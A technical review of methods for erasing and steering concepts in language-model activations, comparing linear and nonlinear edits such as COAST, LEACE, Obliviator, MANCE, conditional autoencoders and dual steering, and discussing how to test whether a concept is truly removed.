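Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering refusal in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured side effects on six benchmarks of general abilities, with 100 questions each. At the same rate of steering success, models steered with COAST were up to 20 percentage points more accurate on these benchmarks than models steered with ordinary vector addition.

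But Slerp, which does not use the weighting matrix, performed almost as well as COAST. COAST's average steering success was 0.2 to 2.1 points higher in three models and 0.7 points lower in the fourth, and its average accuracy differed by at most 0.33 points. COAST's advantage over vector addition therefore seems to come mostly from preserving the activation's length and controlling its final angle.

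In one model, the correlation between damage and accuracy was also stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. This is weak evidence for the weighting matrix because the comparison included different steering strengths. Stronger steering would probably reduce accuracy and increase the damage under almost any reasonable weighting.

General benchmarks can also miss changes in concepts closely related to the target. Goyal and Daumé's *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* found that steering had mostly small side effects on general abilities and related behaviour in ordinary tests, but larger effects on related behaviour when the inputs differed from the training data.

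### Medical errors that steering could not repair

Steering can also damage a model's performance without producing the intended change. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to correct Llama 3.1 8B's errors on medical exam questions. The model answered each training question ten times, reasoning step by step. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the question right at least 60% of the time and the wrong response was longer than 200 tokens. Nearly all wrong responses were that long, so in practice the label covers errors on questions the model usually gets right.

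A probe at the end of the response distinguished overthinking from other errors only moderately well. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class, and it detected 34% of the overthinking errors. Another probe distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then tested 29 configurations of linear steering. The configurations used differences between class means, probe weights and subspaces of up to five dimensions, at various layers and strengths. The table shows representative results, mostly on 1,273 new questions. It also includes two other kinds of edit.

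| Edit | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vector matched to the detected type of error | −0.2 |
| Matched vectors at three layers | +0.2 |
| Matched vectors at five layers | −1.6 |
| Vectors computed at the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Shared vector from incorrect to correct answers (uniform steering) | −12.1 |
| Ablation of the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Ablation of random directions | +0.3 on average |
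| Learned nonlinear edit | +2.8 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from −2.8 to +2.4, so matched steering could still have a small benefit. A programming error is unlikely to explain the failure, because the same code successfully steered refusal. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, so it clearly affected the model. It also failed to help in Qwen2.5-7B and on science and mathematics questions.

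The model could still answer many more questions correctly. Taking the most common of ten answers raised its overall accuracy by 7.4 points.

### A geometric limit or an unused signal?

Ablating the overthinking direction made 177 correct answers wrong and 131 wrong answers right, a net loss of 3.6 points. This suggests that the direction affects the model's answers, contrary to the possible explanation that the model does not use the signal the probe detects. However, the random control is weak, as in concept scrubbing, because random directions usually carry less of the activations' variance. Adjusting the overthinking direction for the spread within each class also reduced the loss to 2.1 points, which could be due to chance.

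Liu favours the explanation that overthinking shares a direction with the computation the model needs to answer correctly. About 88% of the average error vector's squared length lies along a direction common to all the error types, compared with 0.1% for the refusal vector, which steers successfully. But this contrast does not make the measure a good predictor of steerability, because the figure for a random vector would typically be about 0.02%, and there is no reason to expect a random vector to steer anything.

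The overlap also doesn't explain why uniform steering was so much more harmful than matched steering. An 88% share corresponds to a cosine of about 0.94, so the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Where or when they were applied may have mattered more.

Liu also acknowledges that correct reasoning may itself require the overthinking direction. The experiments cannot distinguish this from overlap between two separate signals. A more precise edit might change one signal and spare the other if they are separate, but no edit can remove a direction that correct reasoning requires without harming the reasoning.

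The signal could also be a consequence of the error, in which case changing it would not necessarily repair the reasoning. A probe for overthinking scored only 54.4% at the end of the prompt, before the model started to answer, where chance was 50%. The signal therefore appears mainly while the model is writing its response.

Even if the signal does help cause the errors, a fixed vector faces a further problem because the right change depends on the question, as it does for concepts with high granularity. One answer may need to change from A to C, and another from C to A. Consistent with this, steering made the model favour one answer option, which accounted for 33% to 52% of its answers. This would be a geometric limit on using the same vector for every question, and it could arise even if overthinking did not overlap with any other concept.

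The learned nonlinear edit avoids this restriction because a small neural network calculates a different change for each activation. It corrected 140 answers and damaged 104, a net gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.025). With about 30 edits tested, one result this good could easily arise by chance. Even if the gain is real, it may have come from adapting the edit to each activation, which an affine edit can also do. Liu tested simple projections but not the full LEACE edit or a trained affine map, so the experiment does not show that the edit had to be nonlinear.

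## Methods that go beyond linear projection

Liu's learned edit calculated a separate change for each activation, as do four more systematic methods. Obliviator, MANCE and the conditional autoencoder erase a concept so that neither linear nor nonlinear probes can recover it, while dual steering changes a concept with as little effect as possible on the rest of the model's output. None of these methods is a fixed linear map, so the overlap bound does not apply and they can use different directions for different inputs. The dependence limit still applies to the three erasers because it covers every kind of edit.

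### Obliviator

LEACE removes all covariance between the activation's coordinates and the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, extend this condition to nonlinear features. They measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). One kernel assigns a long list of features to the edited activation Z, another does the same for the concept A, and HSIC adds up the squared covariances between the two lists:

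HSIC(Z, A) = Σᵢⱼ Cov(φᵢ(Z), ψⱼ(A))²

With a rich enough kernel, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only if Z and A are independent. In the earlier example of two classes with equal means but variances of 1 and 9, a kernel whose features include x² detects the dependence, because the covariance between x² and the class is 2.

Kernelised erasure deletes a direction from such a feature list, but a later probe can still combine the remaining features nonlinearly. Obliviator instead lowers the HSIC between its own output and the concept. It works in rounds of two steps:

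1. A small neural network turns each activation into a new vector Z. Its training loss is HSIC(Z, A) minus weighted terms for the HSIC between Z and the original activation, between Z and the network's input, and, if labels are available, between Z and a task to protect. Without these terms, the network could reach zero loss by giving every input the same output.
2. Obliviator then computes nonlinear functions of Z that vary strongly with the original activation and the task but have zero covariance with the concept's features. The values of these functions become the input to a new network in the next round.

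The second step solves an eigenvalue problem, and a threshold on the eigenvalues determines how many functions it keeps, so the output can have a different number of dimensions from the original activation. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) point out in *MANCE* that this prevents researchers from inserting the output back into the model, which expects a vector of the original size. Even an output of the right size would be in new coordinates that do not match the next layer's weights. Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator only on stored activations, by training new classifiers on its outputs.

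On fine-tuned BERT activations from three datasets, nonlinear probes still scored 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after erasure with the best earlier methods. Obliviator brought such probes close to chance. With access to the profession labels, it erased gender from DeepSeek-7B's encodings of biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy at predicting professions, but the loss was larger for BERT. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off between erasing gender and predicting profession reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link between the two in the world.

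The comparison supports part of this conclusion. The dependence limit depends only on how gender and profession occur together in the data, so it is the same for both models, and BERT's additional loss must come from its activations or from the method. But the limit still applies to DeepSeek, and a small loss shows only that the limit is not very restrictive on this dataset.

Erasing one concept while preserving another becomes harder when the two are more strongly related. Akbari and colleagues tested this on tweets labelled by sentiment and by dialect, which the dataset uses as a proxy for race. In one version, 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. Accuracy at predicting sentiment fell further during erasure as they skewed the data more. They attribute this larger drop to a biased estimate of HSIC.

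Under the dependence limit, accuracy should fall even with a perfect estimate. Suppose two dialect groups have the same number of tweets, and 80% of the tweets in the first group and 20% in the second are happy. A classifier whose predictions are independent of dialect must label the same share q of each group as happy. For any q between 20% and 80%, it mislabels at least 80% − q of the first group and q − 20% of the second. These minimum error rates add up to 60 points, which averages to 30% across the two groups, so at most 70% of the predictions can be right.

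### MANCE and its manifold hypothesis

Avitan and colleagues start from the idea that activations from natural inputs lie near a manifold, a curved surface of lower dimension than the activation space. Their manifold constraint hypothesis is that, among edits with the same effect on the target concept, those that stay on this surface do less damage to other concepts. For example, an edit could follow the circle of weekdays instead of cutting across it, but this requires a different direction at each point.

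MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure) edits each activation x in small steps. Each round has three parts:

1. It finds the nearest neighbours of x among the unedited activations. The directions in which these neighbours vary most give an estimate of the tangent space, the flat space that best approximates the manifold near x.
2. It computes the gradient of a nonlinear probe for the concept, which is the direction in which the probe's output rises fastest, and projects this gradient onto the tangent space. Directions in which the neighbours vary more receive more weight. The result, scaled to length 1, is û.
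3. It replaces x with x − λ(x·û)û. The number λ is as large as possible without exceeding 64 or moving x by more than a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

The cap on the step matters because the tangent space approximates the manifold only near x. MANCE repeats the step for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds to find any remaining signal.

Two variants, MANCE+ and MANCE++, first apply deletions that can be computed with a simple formula. Both begin with LEACE, and MANCE++ then deletes the two directions in which the two classes' covariances differ most. In the example with unequal variances, this second deletion would remove x.

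### Leakage over 119 settings

Avitan and colleagues tested the methods in 119 settings. For the 39 text settings, they took activations from the middle layers of 13 language models and erased sycophancy (with answer preference as the control concept), gender (with profession as the control) or safety (with helpfulness as the control). The other 80 settings used images of faces.

They defined leakage as the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the majority class. For each method, they set a limit on how far accuracy on the control concept could fall and reported the step with the least leakage within that limit. The table gives the mean leakage in percentage points for the text settings. The number in brackets is the number of settings in which the method stayed within the limit.

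| Method | Control accuracy falls by at most 1 point | Control accuracy falls by at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 1.8 (39) |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (38) | 0.7 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 (20) | 10.0 (32) |

The figures for Obliviator are uncertain because the paper reports elsewhere that it stayed within the one-point limit in only 13 settings and had no leakage in those.

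The gains came from gender and safety, since linear erasure had already reduced sycophancy probes to chance. For gender, LEACE and the covariance step together left 14.8 points of leakage, which MANCE++ reduced to 1.0. MANCE++ brought gender probes to chance in 3 of the 13 models when a drop of up to one point in profession accuracy was allowed, and in 12 when the limit was five points.

These results are somewhat optimistic because Avitan and colleagues chose the best step using the test data. With 2,400 test examples, the measured accuracy of a probe at chance typically varies by about one percentage point, so choosing the lowest of many measurements makes leakage look smaller than it is. Choosing the step on a separate set of examples would avoid this.

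The image experiments show the effect of dependence more clearly. The researchers erased each of 40 facial attributes, using either the five least correlated or the five most correlated attributes as controls. With a limit of one point on the drop in average control accuracy, MANCE++ stayed within the limit for 39 of the 40 attributes with the least correlated controls, but for only 19 with the most correlated ones. Obliviator did so for 15 and 2, respectively. With a three-point limit, the counts rose to 40 and 34 for MANCE++ and 29 and 15 for Obliviator.

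Even a method that avoids unnecessary damage should do worse when the control attributes are correlated with the erased one, because of the dependence limit. The attributes "male" and "wearing lipstick" have a correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value. If both were evenly split, they would be as dependent as gender and profession in the nurse and surgeon example. No method could then erase "male" completely and leave "wearing lipstick" predictable with more than 60% accuracy.

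### Was the manifold constraint responsible?

The unconstrained version in the table follows the probe's full gradient instead of projecting it onto the tangent space. It had more leakage than MANCE++ and exceeded the limits on control damage more often. Avitan and colleagues attribute the gains to the manifold constraint.

However, the comparison does not quite test their hypothesis, which concerns edits with the same effect on the target concept. They gave every activation in the unconstrained version the same λ, 29.31, the average in MANCE++. Using this shared λ does not even match how far the activations move, because that distance is λ|x·û|. For example, suppose the cap is 1 and two activations have readings x·û of 0.1 and 10. MANCE sets λ to 10 and 0.1, so both move by 1. With the average λ of 5.05, the first would move by about 0.5 and the second by 50.5.

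A few very large steps could cause much of the damage to control concepts. Comparing the methods at equal control damage partly corrects for the mismatch, but the unconstrained version lacks both the cap and the projection. Removing only the projection and keeping the cap would show whether the manifold itself matters.

MANCE's output has the same length as the original activation, so researchers could insert it back into the model, but Avitan and colleagues tested it only on stored activations. Inside a model, the edit would not remove copies of the concept in other layers or at other tokens. It would also be slow, because every new activation requires a search for neighbours and repeated estimates of the tangent space. Fitting and applying MANCE to one dataset took about eight minutes on a fast graphics processor, compared with four seconds for LEACE.

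### A conditional autoencoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder whose decoder receives the concept separately. An encoder e turns the activation X into a code Z = e(X), and a decoder d reconstructs X from Z and the concept label C. Training minimizes

‖X − d(Z, C)‖² + λ HSIC(Z, C)

The first term keeps information in the code, and the second removes the concept from the code. The two terms need not conflict, because the decoder already has the concept label and the code only has to supply everything else.

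If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C, then the code contains as much information about the activation as complete erasure allows:

I(X;Z) = H(X|C)

This is the upper bound from *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*. The proof starts from the same equation as that bound and expands its last term:

I(X;Z) = I(C;Z) + I(X;Z|C) = I(C;Z) + H(X|C) − H(X|Z,C)

I(C;Z) is zero when C and Z are independent, and H(X|Z,C) is zero when reconstruction is perfect. In the 50,000-word example, the code would identify the pair "king" and "queen", and the decoder would use the gender label to recover the word.

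Simai and colleagues assume that the activation is determined by the concept C and a second factor U, which contains everything else and is independent of C. Under this assumption, H(X|C) equals H(U), so the code preserves all of U. They acknowledge that this is idealized because, for example, gender and profession are not independent in real biographies.

The nurse and surgeon example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a biography contains only gender and profession, and the code records only whether the profession is typical for the person's gender. The profession is typical for 90% of women and 90% of men, so the code is independent of gender. A decoder given the code and the gender can reconstruct the biography perfectly. Both conditions of the theorem therefore hold, and the code contains 0.47 bits of information about the biography, the most that any edit can keep.

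Yet the code alone contains no information about profession, because half of the "typical" biographies belong to female nurses and half to male surgeons. The earlier edit with three labels kept 0.2 bits about profession. The theorem guarantees that the code preserves U, the factor independent of gender, but in this example U is typicality, not profession. Steering has the same problem, because decoding a female nurse's code with the label "male" produces a male surgeon. This is the only deterministic code that meets both conditions in this example, up to renaming its two values.

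### Relaxing the independence assumption

Simai and colleagues simulated what happens when the concept depends on part of U. They drew three independent, normally distributed numbers U₀, U₁ and U₂, then computed a score

s = αU₀ + √(1 − α²) ε

where ε is random noise. The concept was the quarter of the distribution into which the score fell. At α = 0 the concept is independent of U, and at α = 1 it is completely determined by U₀. A fixed nonlinear function combined U and the concept into a 16-dimensional activation.

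A nonlinear probe predicted the concept from the code no better than chance at every value of α. The code preserved U₁ and U₂ almost perfectly. Information about U₀, which conflicted with erasure, declined gradually as α increased, but most of it remained up to α = 0.5.

The researchers also changed the concept label given to the decoder and compared the result with the activation that the true function would have produced. The mean squared error rose from 0.011 at α = 0 to 0.206 at α = 1, while leaving the activation unchanged gave an error of about 1.5. A classifier still recognized the new concept every time, so its success rate did not reflect the drop in steering accuracy.

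### Results against several kinds of probe

Simai and colleagues tested real BERT activations for the concept with three kinds of nonlinear probe besides the neural network used in their main experiments. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the edited activations. The first two columns are for biographies. The other two are for two tweet datasets, one for predicting whether a tweet mentions another user and one for predicting whether it is happy or sad.

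| Probe | Gender | Profession | Dialect (mention dataset) | Dialect (sentiment dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55.6% | 73.3% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Kernel classifier | 54.3% | 75.4% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 74.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |
| Guessing the majority class | 53.7% | – | 50.1% | 63.1% |

Gender accuracy differed from the majority baseline by 0.6 to 3.1 points, while profession accuracy was 73% to 75%, down from about 80% on the original activations. In the mention dataset, nearest neighbours beat the baseline by 7.2 points, but the neural network beat it by only 2.8, so testing with the neural network alone would have missed much of the leakage.

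The researchers also found remaining dependence with a statistical test. They computed HSIC between the code and the concept on 20 separate samples of new data, then compared each value with those they got after shuffling the concept labels. If the code were independent of the concept, about one sample in 20 would show significant dependence. None did with 1,000 examples per sample, but with 5,000, 13 of the 20 did in the mention dataset and 10 in the sentiment dataset. The remaining dependence is weak, but the code does not satisfy the theorem's condition of exact independence.

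The autoencoder still preserved much more profession information than Obliviator. When both methods had reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from BERT's activations on the biographies to about 56%, profession accuracy was about 74% with the autoencoder. With Obliviator, it was 61% when the method used profession labels during erasure and 56% when it did not. The data and the activations were the same, so neither the dependence limit nor BERT's geometry can explain this gap. A better method could have avoided at least 13 points of Obliviator's loss on BERT.

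Simai and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two methods preserve information. Obliviator optimizes for a high HSIC between its output and the original activation. But HSIC depends on the output's scale and shape as well as the information it contains. Multiplying the output by a small number loses no information, yet it can reduce HSIC almost to zero.

### The autoencoder inside a running model

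Simai and colleagues also used their autoencoder to steer models as they run. The code cannot replace the activation because it has a different length, so they replaced the activation with the decoder's output for a concept value the user chooses. They edited the final activation, just before the output layer, because attention in later layers can partly undo an earlier edit by reading tokens that the edit did not touch.

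Replacing the whole activation with an autoencoder's output worked badly. In Qwen2.5-7B, an autoencoder with a 512-dimensional code raised the perplexity of the generated text from 3.44 to 2,807. Perplexity is higher when the unedited model assigns the text a lower probability. Encoding and decoding each activation without changing the concept also produced unusable text, so the problem was reconstruction error. Using a 2,048-dimensional code and more training data lowered the perplexity to 10.9.

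The researchers therefore kept the original activation h and added only the difference between two decoder outputs:

h′ = h + β[d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)]

Here c is the original concept value, c′ is the new one and β sets the strength. The reconstruction errors in the two outputs largely cancel, but h′ contains the original activation, so the erasure theorem no longer applies. Later probes can still use any information in that activation that the added term does not cancel.

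At β = 1, this lowered the average toxicity score of Qwen's continuations from 0.163 to 0.074, with a perplexity of 3.81. Linear steering with a fixed vector did almost as well, with a toxicity of 0.076 and a perplexity of 4.03, and its continuations were about as closely related to the prompts. In a test on gender with Llama 2 7B, the fixed vector made words for the target gender more likely in 92.6% of cases with a perplexity of 2.36, slightly better than the autoencoder's 89.5% and 2.46. But it left a few words of the original gender in the text, while the autoencoder left none.

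### Dual steering

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* leaves the concept direction unchanged and addresses how best to use it. It starts from the premise that two final activations should count as close if they produce similar word probabilities, even if their Euclidean distance is large. As in the work on the causal inner product, the probability of word y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's output vector.

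Suppose a linear probe with weight vector β detects the concept, and we want to raise its reading to a chosen value. Among all activations with that reading, the closest in Euclidean distance is λ₀ + tβ for some number t, which is ordinary steering. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, instead minimize the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new word probabilities:

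D(P₀‖P) = Σ P₀(y) log(P₀(y)/P(y))

This is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and large if a word that was likely becomes very unlikely.

Let φ(λ) be the average of the output vectors, weighted by the words' probabilities under λ. Apart from a constant, the KL divergence equals log Σ exp(λ·γ(y)) − λ·φ(λ₀), and its derivative is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, no small move that keeps the probe reading constant can lower the divergence, so this derivative must point along β:

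φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

Dual steering therefore adds the probe's direction to the average output vector instead of adding it to the activation.

In a three-word example, the output vectors are (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0, 1) for "friend". At the activation λ₀ = (−2.2, 0), their probabilities are 89%, 1% and 10%. The odds of "mother" over "father" depend only on the first coordinate, so the probe's direction is (1, 0). Ordinary steering makes these two words equally likely by moving the activation to (0, 0), but this also raises "friend" from 10% to 33%. Dual steering moves the activation to about (0, −1.52), which gives "father" and "mother" probabilities of 45% each and keeps "friend" at 10%.

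There is usually no simple formula for the new activation, so the method follows the path in small steps Δ, each of which solves

Cov(γ) Δ = εβ

Here ε is a small number, and the covariance of the output vectors weights each word by its current probability. The step has the same form as COAST's least damaging steering vector, except that the matrix comes from the model's current predictions and so changes with every context. If nearly all the probability falls on a few words, the equation may have no solution. Park and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix, which makes the result approximate.

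### What the proof about dual steering covers

Park and colleagues also prove, under two assumptions, that dual steering changes the rest of the output as little as possible. The first assumption is that the probe is ideal, meaning that all activations with the same probe reading give the concept the same probability. They call this assumption stringent because a probe trained on finite data may fail on activations unlike its training examples.

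The second assumption is that the concept and the other content vary independently in the model's predictions. Words such as "father" and "mother" form pairs, and the ratio between the two words must be the same in every pair. If "father" is twice as likely as "mother", "uncle" must be twice as likely as "aunt". The KL divergence then splits into two parts:

D(P₀‖P) = m · D(concept) + D(everything else)

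The number m is the total probability of all the pairs before steering, so it does not depend on the edit. D(concept) is the same for all activations with the chosen probe reading. Minimizing the total divergence therefore minimizes the change in everything else. If the divergence were measured from the new probabilities to the old ones, m would be the pairs' probability after steering, and an edit could lower the total divergence by moving probability to unrelated words.

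Dual steering is not meant to hide the concept, so the mutual-information bound on erasure does not limit it. But statistical dependence can violate the second assumption. If the context makes "actor" more likely than "actress" but "waitress" more likely than "waiter", no single concept probability describes both pairs, and the guarantee about the rest of the output no longer follows.

Park and colleagues compared the two kinds of steering in Gemma-3-4B, on concepts such as verb forms and English versus French, and in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. At the same probability of the target concept, dual steering generally preserved the other outputs better. For example, when they used ordinary steering to move MetaCLIP-2 from "cat" to "dog", the model ranked a picture with both animals first at intermediate strengths. Ordinary steering came closer to matching dual steering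 when its direction was the difference between mean activations, because for several concepts this kept the total probability of the word pairs nearly constant, but it could still change the ranking of unrelated outputs.

The proof applies only to activations that go directly into a softmax with fixed output vectors, which in a language model means the final activation. Most steering edits activations in earlier layers, where the effect on word probabilities also depends on all the layers that follow. Park and colleagues leave that case to future research.

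## What would show that a method escapes the limits

A method escapes the limits of linear editing if, for the same effect on the target concept, it damages other concepts less than the least damaging linear edit possible. No single test can establish this, because an edit can pass most tests for the wrong reason. The table lists seven tests and the mistaken conclusion each rules out.

| Test | Mistaken conclusion |
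|---|---|
| Train new probes of several kinds on the edited activations | The concept is gone, when only one kind of probe has lost it |
| Compare with random edits of the same dimension and size | Losing the concept caused the damage, when any edit that large would have |
| Choose control concepts before the edit, including some that correlate strongly with the target | The edit is selective, when nobody measured the concepts most at risk |
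| Compare methods at the same effect on the target | One method is gentler, when it has only done less |
| Test inputs with and without the target | The edit acts on the concept, when it shifts every output alike |
| Test data from a new distribution | The edit works in general, when it suits only the data used to fit it |
| Let the model finish its forward pass and measure the output | The model has lost the concept, when later layers recover it |

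### Choosing fair comparisons

A random edit should match the real one in how much of the activation it removes, as well as in its number of dimensions. Jiang describes how a probe can produce a direction that carries little of the activation. Researchers often rescale each coordinate to variance 1 before they train a probe. Converting the weights back divides them by the coordinates' standard deviations, which gives more weight to coordinates that hardly vary. In the pretrained Mamba on Parity, the resulting direction carried no more of the activation than a random direction did. Ablating it lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but this doesn't show whether the model needs parity. Jiang therefore disregards single-direction ablations when the direction carries less than three times as much of the activation as a random one.

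A nonlinear edit has no subspace for a control to match. One substitute control is to train the same method on shuffled labels and scale its edits so that they move the activations as far as the original edits do.

If an edit damages a control that is independent of the target, the cause must be estimation error or geometry. Some damage to a correlated control may be unavoidable, and researchers have to calculate how much. They should also choose the controls in advance, because almost any edit will leave some of a hundred candidates undamaged.

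Suppose one edit lowers a gender probe's accuracy to 60% and profession accuracy by 2 points, while another lowers the probe's accuracy to 50% and profession accuracy by 3 points. To tell which method is better, we need to compare them at equal effect, either by weakening the second edit until the probe's accuracy is 60% or by strengthening the first until it is 50%.

Tests on a running model also require the probe and the edit to use the same vector. A Mamba block returns its own output and the incoming residual stream separately, and the new stream is their sum. Recording only the incoming stream gives a vector from one block too early. In Jiang's measurements, that vector differed from the new stream by 31% in relative length in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end.

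### When a probe's failure means something

When a probe's accuracy is at chance, the concept may be gone, or the test may have been too small to detect it. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a signal of a given size. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) calculate the power of probes for social attributes, such as gender, in a model's activations.

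They assume that a share α of the texts contains a clue to the concept, such as a pronoun. The activations for these texts form two normally distributed clusters, whose centres are s standard deviations apart along the best direction for telling them apart. The other texts contain no clue, and their activations centre on the midpoint. The highest AUROC that any probe can reach is then

AUROC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

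where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The AUROC compares a random positive text with a random negative one. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts contain a clue, one does, and neither does. Under these assumptions, nonlinear probes cannot do better either, because the texts without a clue contain nothing to find.

If there is no signal at all, the AUROC on n balanced test texts averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). Suppose researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real signal. The best AUROC must then exceed 0.5 by about 2.49 standard deviations. For weak signals, Hai and Li turn this into a threshold for the share of texts with a clue:

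α* ≈ 2.05 × 2.49 / (s√n) ≈ 5.1 / (s√n)

With s = 1 and 1,000 test texts, the threshold is about 16%, and the best AUROC at that share is only about 0.54. If 10% of the texts contained a clue, a test of this size would miss the signal more than half the time, and 80% power would require about 2,700 texts. Below the threshold, Hai and Li recommend reporting that the test was underpowered rather than that the model is unbiased.

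The simple threshold is too low when the clusters are far apart. At a separation of s = 8 and with n = 300, it gives 3.7%, while the full AUROC formula gives 8.7%. All the separations that Hai and Li measured in language models were above 8. After an erasure that leaves only a faint trace, s should be small and the simple threshold should be more accurate.

Both versions also assume that the probe has found the best direction. A probe trained on limited data finds a worse one, so it needs more test data or a stronger signal. Cross-validation, which reuses the same examples for training and testing in turn, adds more noise. Hai and Li found that it raised the standard deviation of the AUROC by 20% to 31% in realistic tests with no signal. Treating five random splits of one dataset as independent experiments produced false alarms 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%.

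In Gemma 3 12B, Avitan and colleagues' nonlinear probe predicted gender with 53.9% accuracy after LEACE, exactly the rate for guessing the majority class. After they deleted two more directions, the accuracy rose to 60.6%. Deleting directions cannot add information, and the difference is too large to be sampling noise with 2,400 test examples, so the first probe appears to have failed to learn a signal that was there.

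Accuracy can also fail to reveal a signal when one class is rare. Suppose 10% of the examples are positive and the two classes are normally distributed with s = 1. The best classifier is right 90.1% of the time, compared with 90% for always answering "negative". A leakage measure based on accuracy would therefore show almost no leakage, even though the classifier's AUROC is 0.76.

One way to check a probe is to add a weak artificial signal to the edited activations and see whether the same training procedure finds it. If it doesn't, the probe's failure to find the concept is only weak evidence that the concept is gone.

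### An output that changes through an unused pathway

Changing a model's output by editing a direction does not prove that the model normally uses that direction. Jiang cites a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues, known as an interpretability illusion. Editing a subspace changes the output as if the edit had changed a feature, but the effect travels through a dormant pathway that the model does not use for that feature on ordinary inputs.

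For example, let the activation be h = (y, 0, y), where the concept y is +1 or −1. The later layers compute 2h₂ + h₃, so h₁ has no effect on the output. On ordinary inputs h₂ is zero, so the output is y and comes entirely from h₃.

A researcher picks an input with y = −1 and replaces its component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from an input with y = +1. This adds (1, 1, 0), which turns (−1, 0, −1) into (0, 1, −1). The output flips to 2 − 1 = 1, as though v carried the concept.

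Ablation is just as misleading. Deleting v leaves (y/2, −y/2, y) and makes the output zero for every input. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the edit had erased the concept, although the third coordinate still holds it unchanged.

The illusion arises because v combines two coordinates. The first varies with the concept, but the later layers don't use it. The second would have an effect if it changed, but it is always zero. Swapping each coordinate separately exposes the illusion, because neither swap changes the output. A probe refitted after the ablation still predicts y perfectly, which shows that the ablation failed.

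### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model has lost a concept because it no longer produces it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of erasure in image generators, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt. In avoidance, the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but the model could still generate it. In destruction, the model becomes less able to generate the concept, whatever the prompt.

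The researchers used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring them back. The table covers gradient ascent, UCE, RECE and STEREO. UCE changes the weights that connect the prompt to the image. RECE repeatedly removes prompt embeddings that would bring the concept back. STEREO searches for prompts that defeat the erasure and trains the model against them. Each figure is the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the concept, so lower is better except in the last row.

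| Test | UCE | RECE | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Prompt embedding learned to evoke the concept | 71.2 | 58.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial prompt | 26.8 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Extra noise at every step | 21.9 | 13.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Finishing an image begun by the original model | 62.1 | 45.4 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0 | 71.7 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

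All four methods seem to work with ordinary prompts. RECE also resists adversarial prompts fairly well, but not learned embeddings. STEREO resists every kind of prompt, but the concept often returns when the edited model finishes an image after the original model has run the first 10 of 50 steps. The two most robust methods also damage unrelated concepts the most.

Some of these tests may recover a concept that the edited model no longer stores. A partly finished image may already contain the concept's outline, and a learned embedding could represent the concept through other things the model can still generate. Running the same tests on a model trained without the concept would show how much of it they recover anyway.

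The counterpart for a language model is to search for prompts or steering vectors that bring the concept back after the edit. Simai and colleagues add a test in which someone who knows the edit's formula reverses it. An invertible edit can be undone this way because it destroys no information, even if it hides the concept from ordinary probes. The researchers applied MiMiC, an affine edit that matches the means and covariances of two classes, to Qwen's activations. A new probe then detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy. Reversing the edit raised accuracy to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% on unedited activations.

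### Telling the causes apart

Estimation error is the cause if more data or a better search makes the edit more selective. Researchers can test this by adding training examples while holding the effect on the target constant. If damage to the controls keeps falling, the direction was still poorly estimated. If the damage stays flat, that is weaker evidence against estimation error, because more data may not fix a poor method. INLP, for example, would choose the wrong first direction in the truth example even with unlimited data.

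Showing that linear edits have a geometric limit requires stronger evidence. Different linear methods, each with enough data, must all reach the same minimum control damage at each level of leakage, and a nonlinear method must then do less damage at the same leakage. The linear and nonlinear edits should have the same training objective. Otherwise, the nonlinear method may do better because it optimizes the right quantity, and a linear edit trained the same way might have done equally well.

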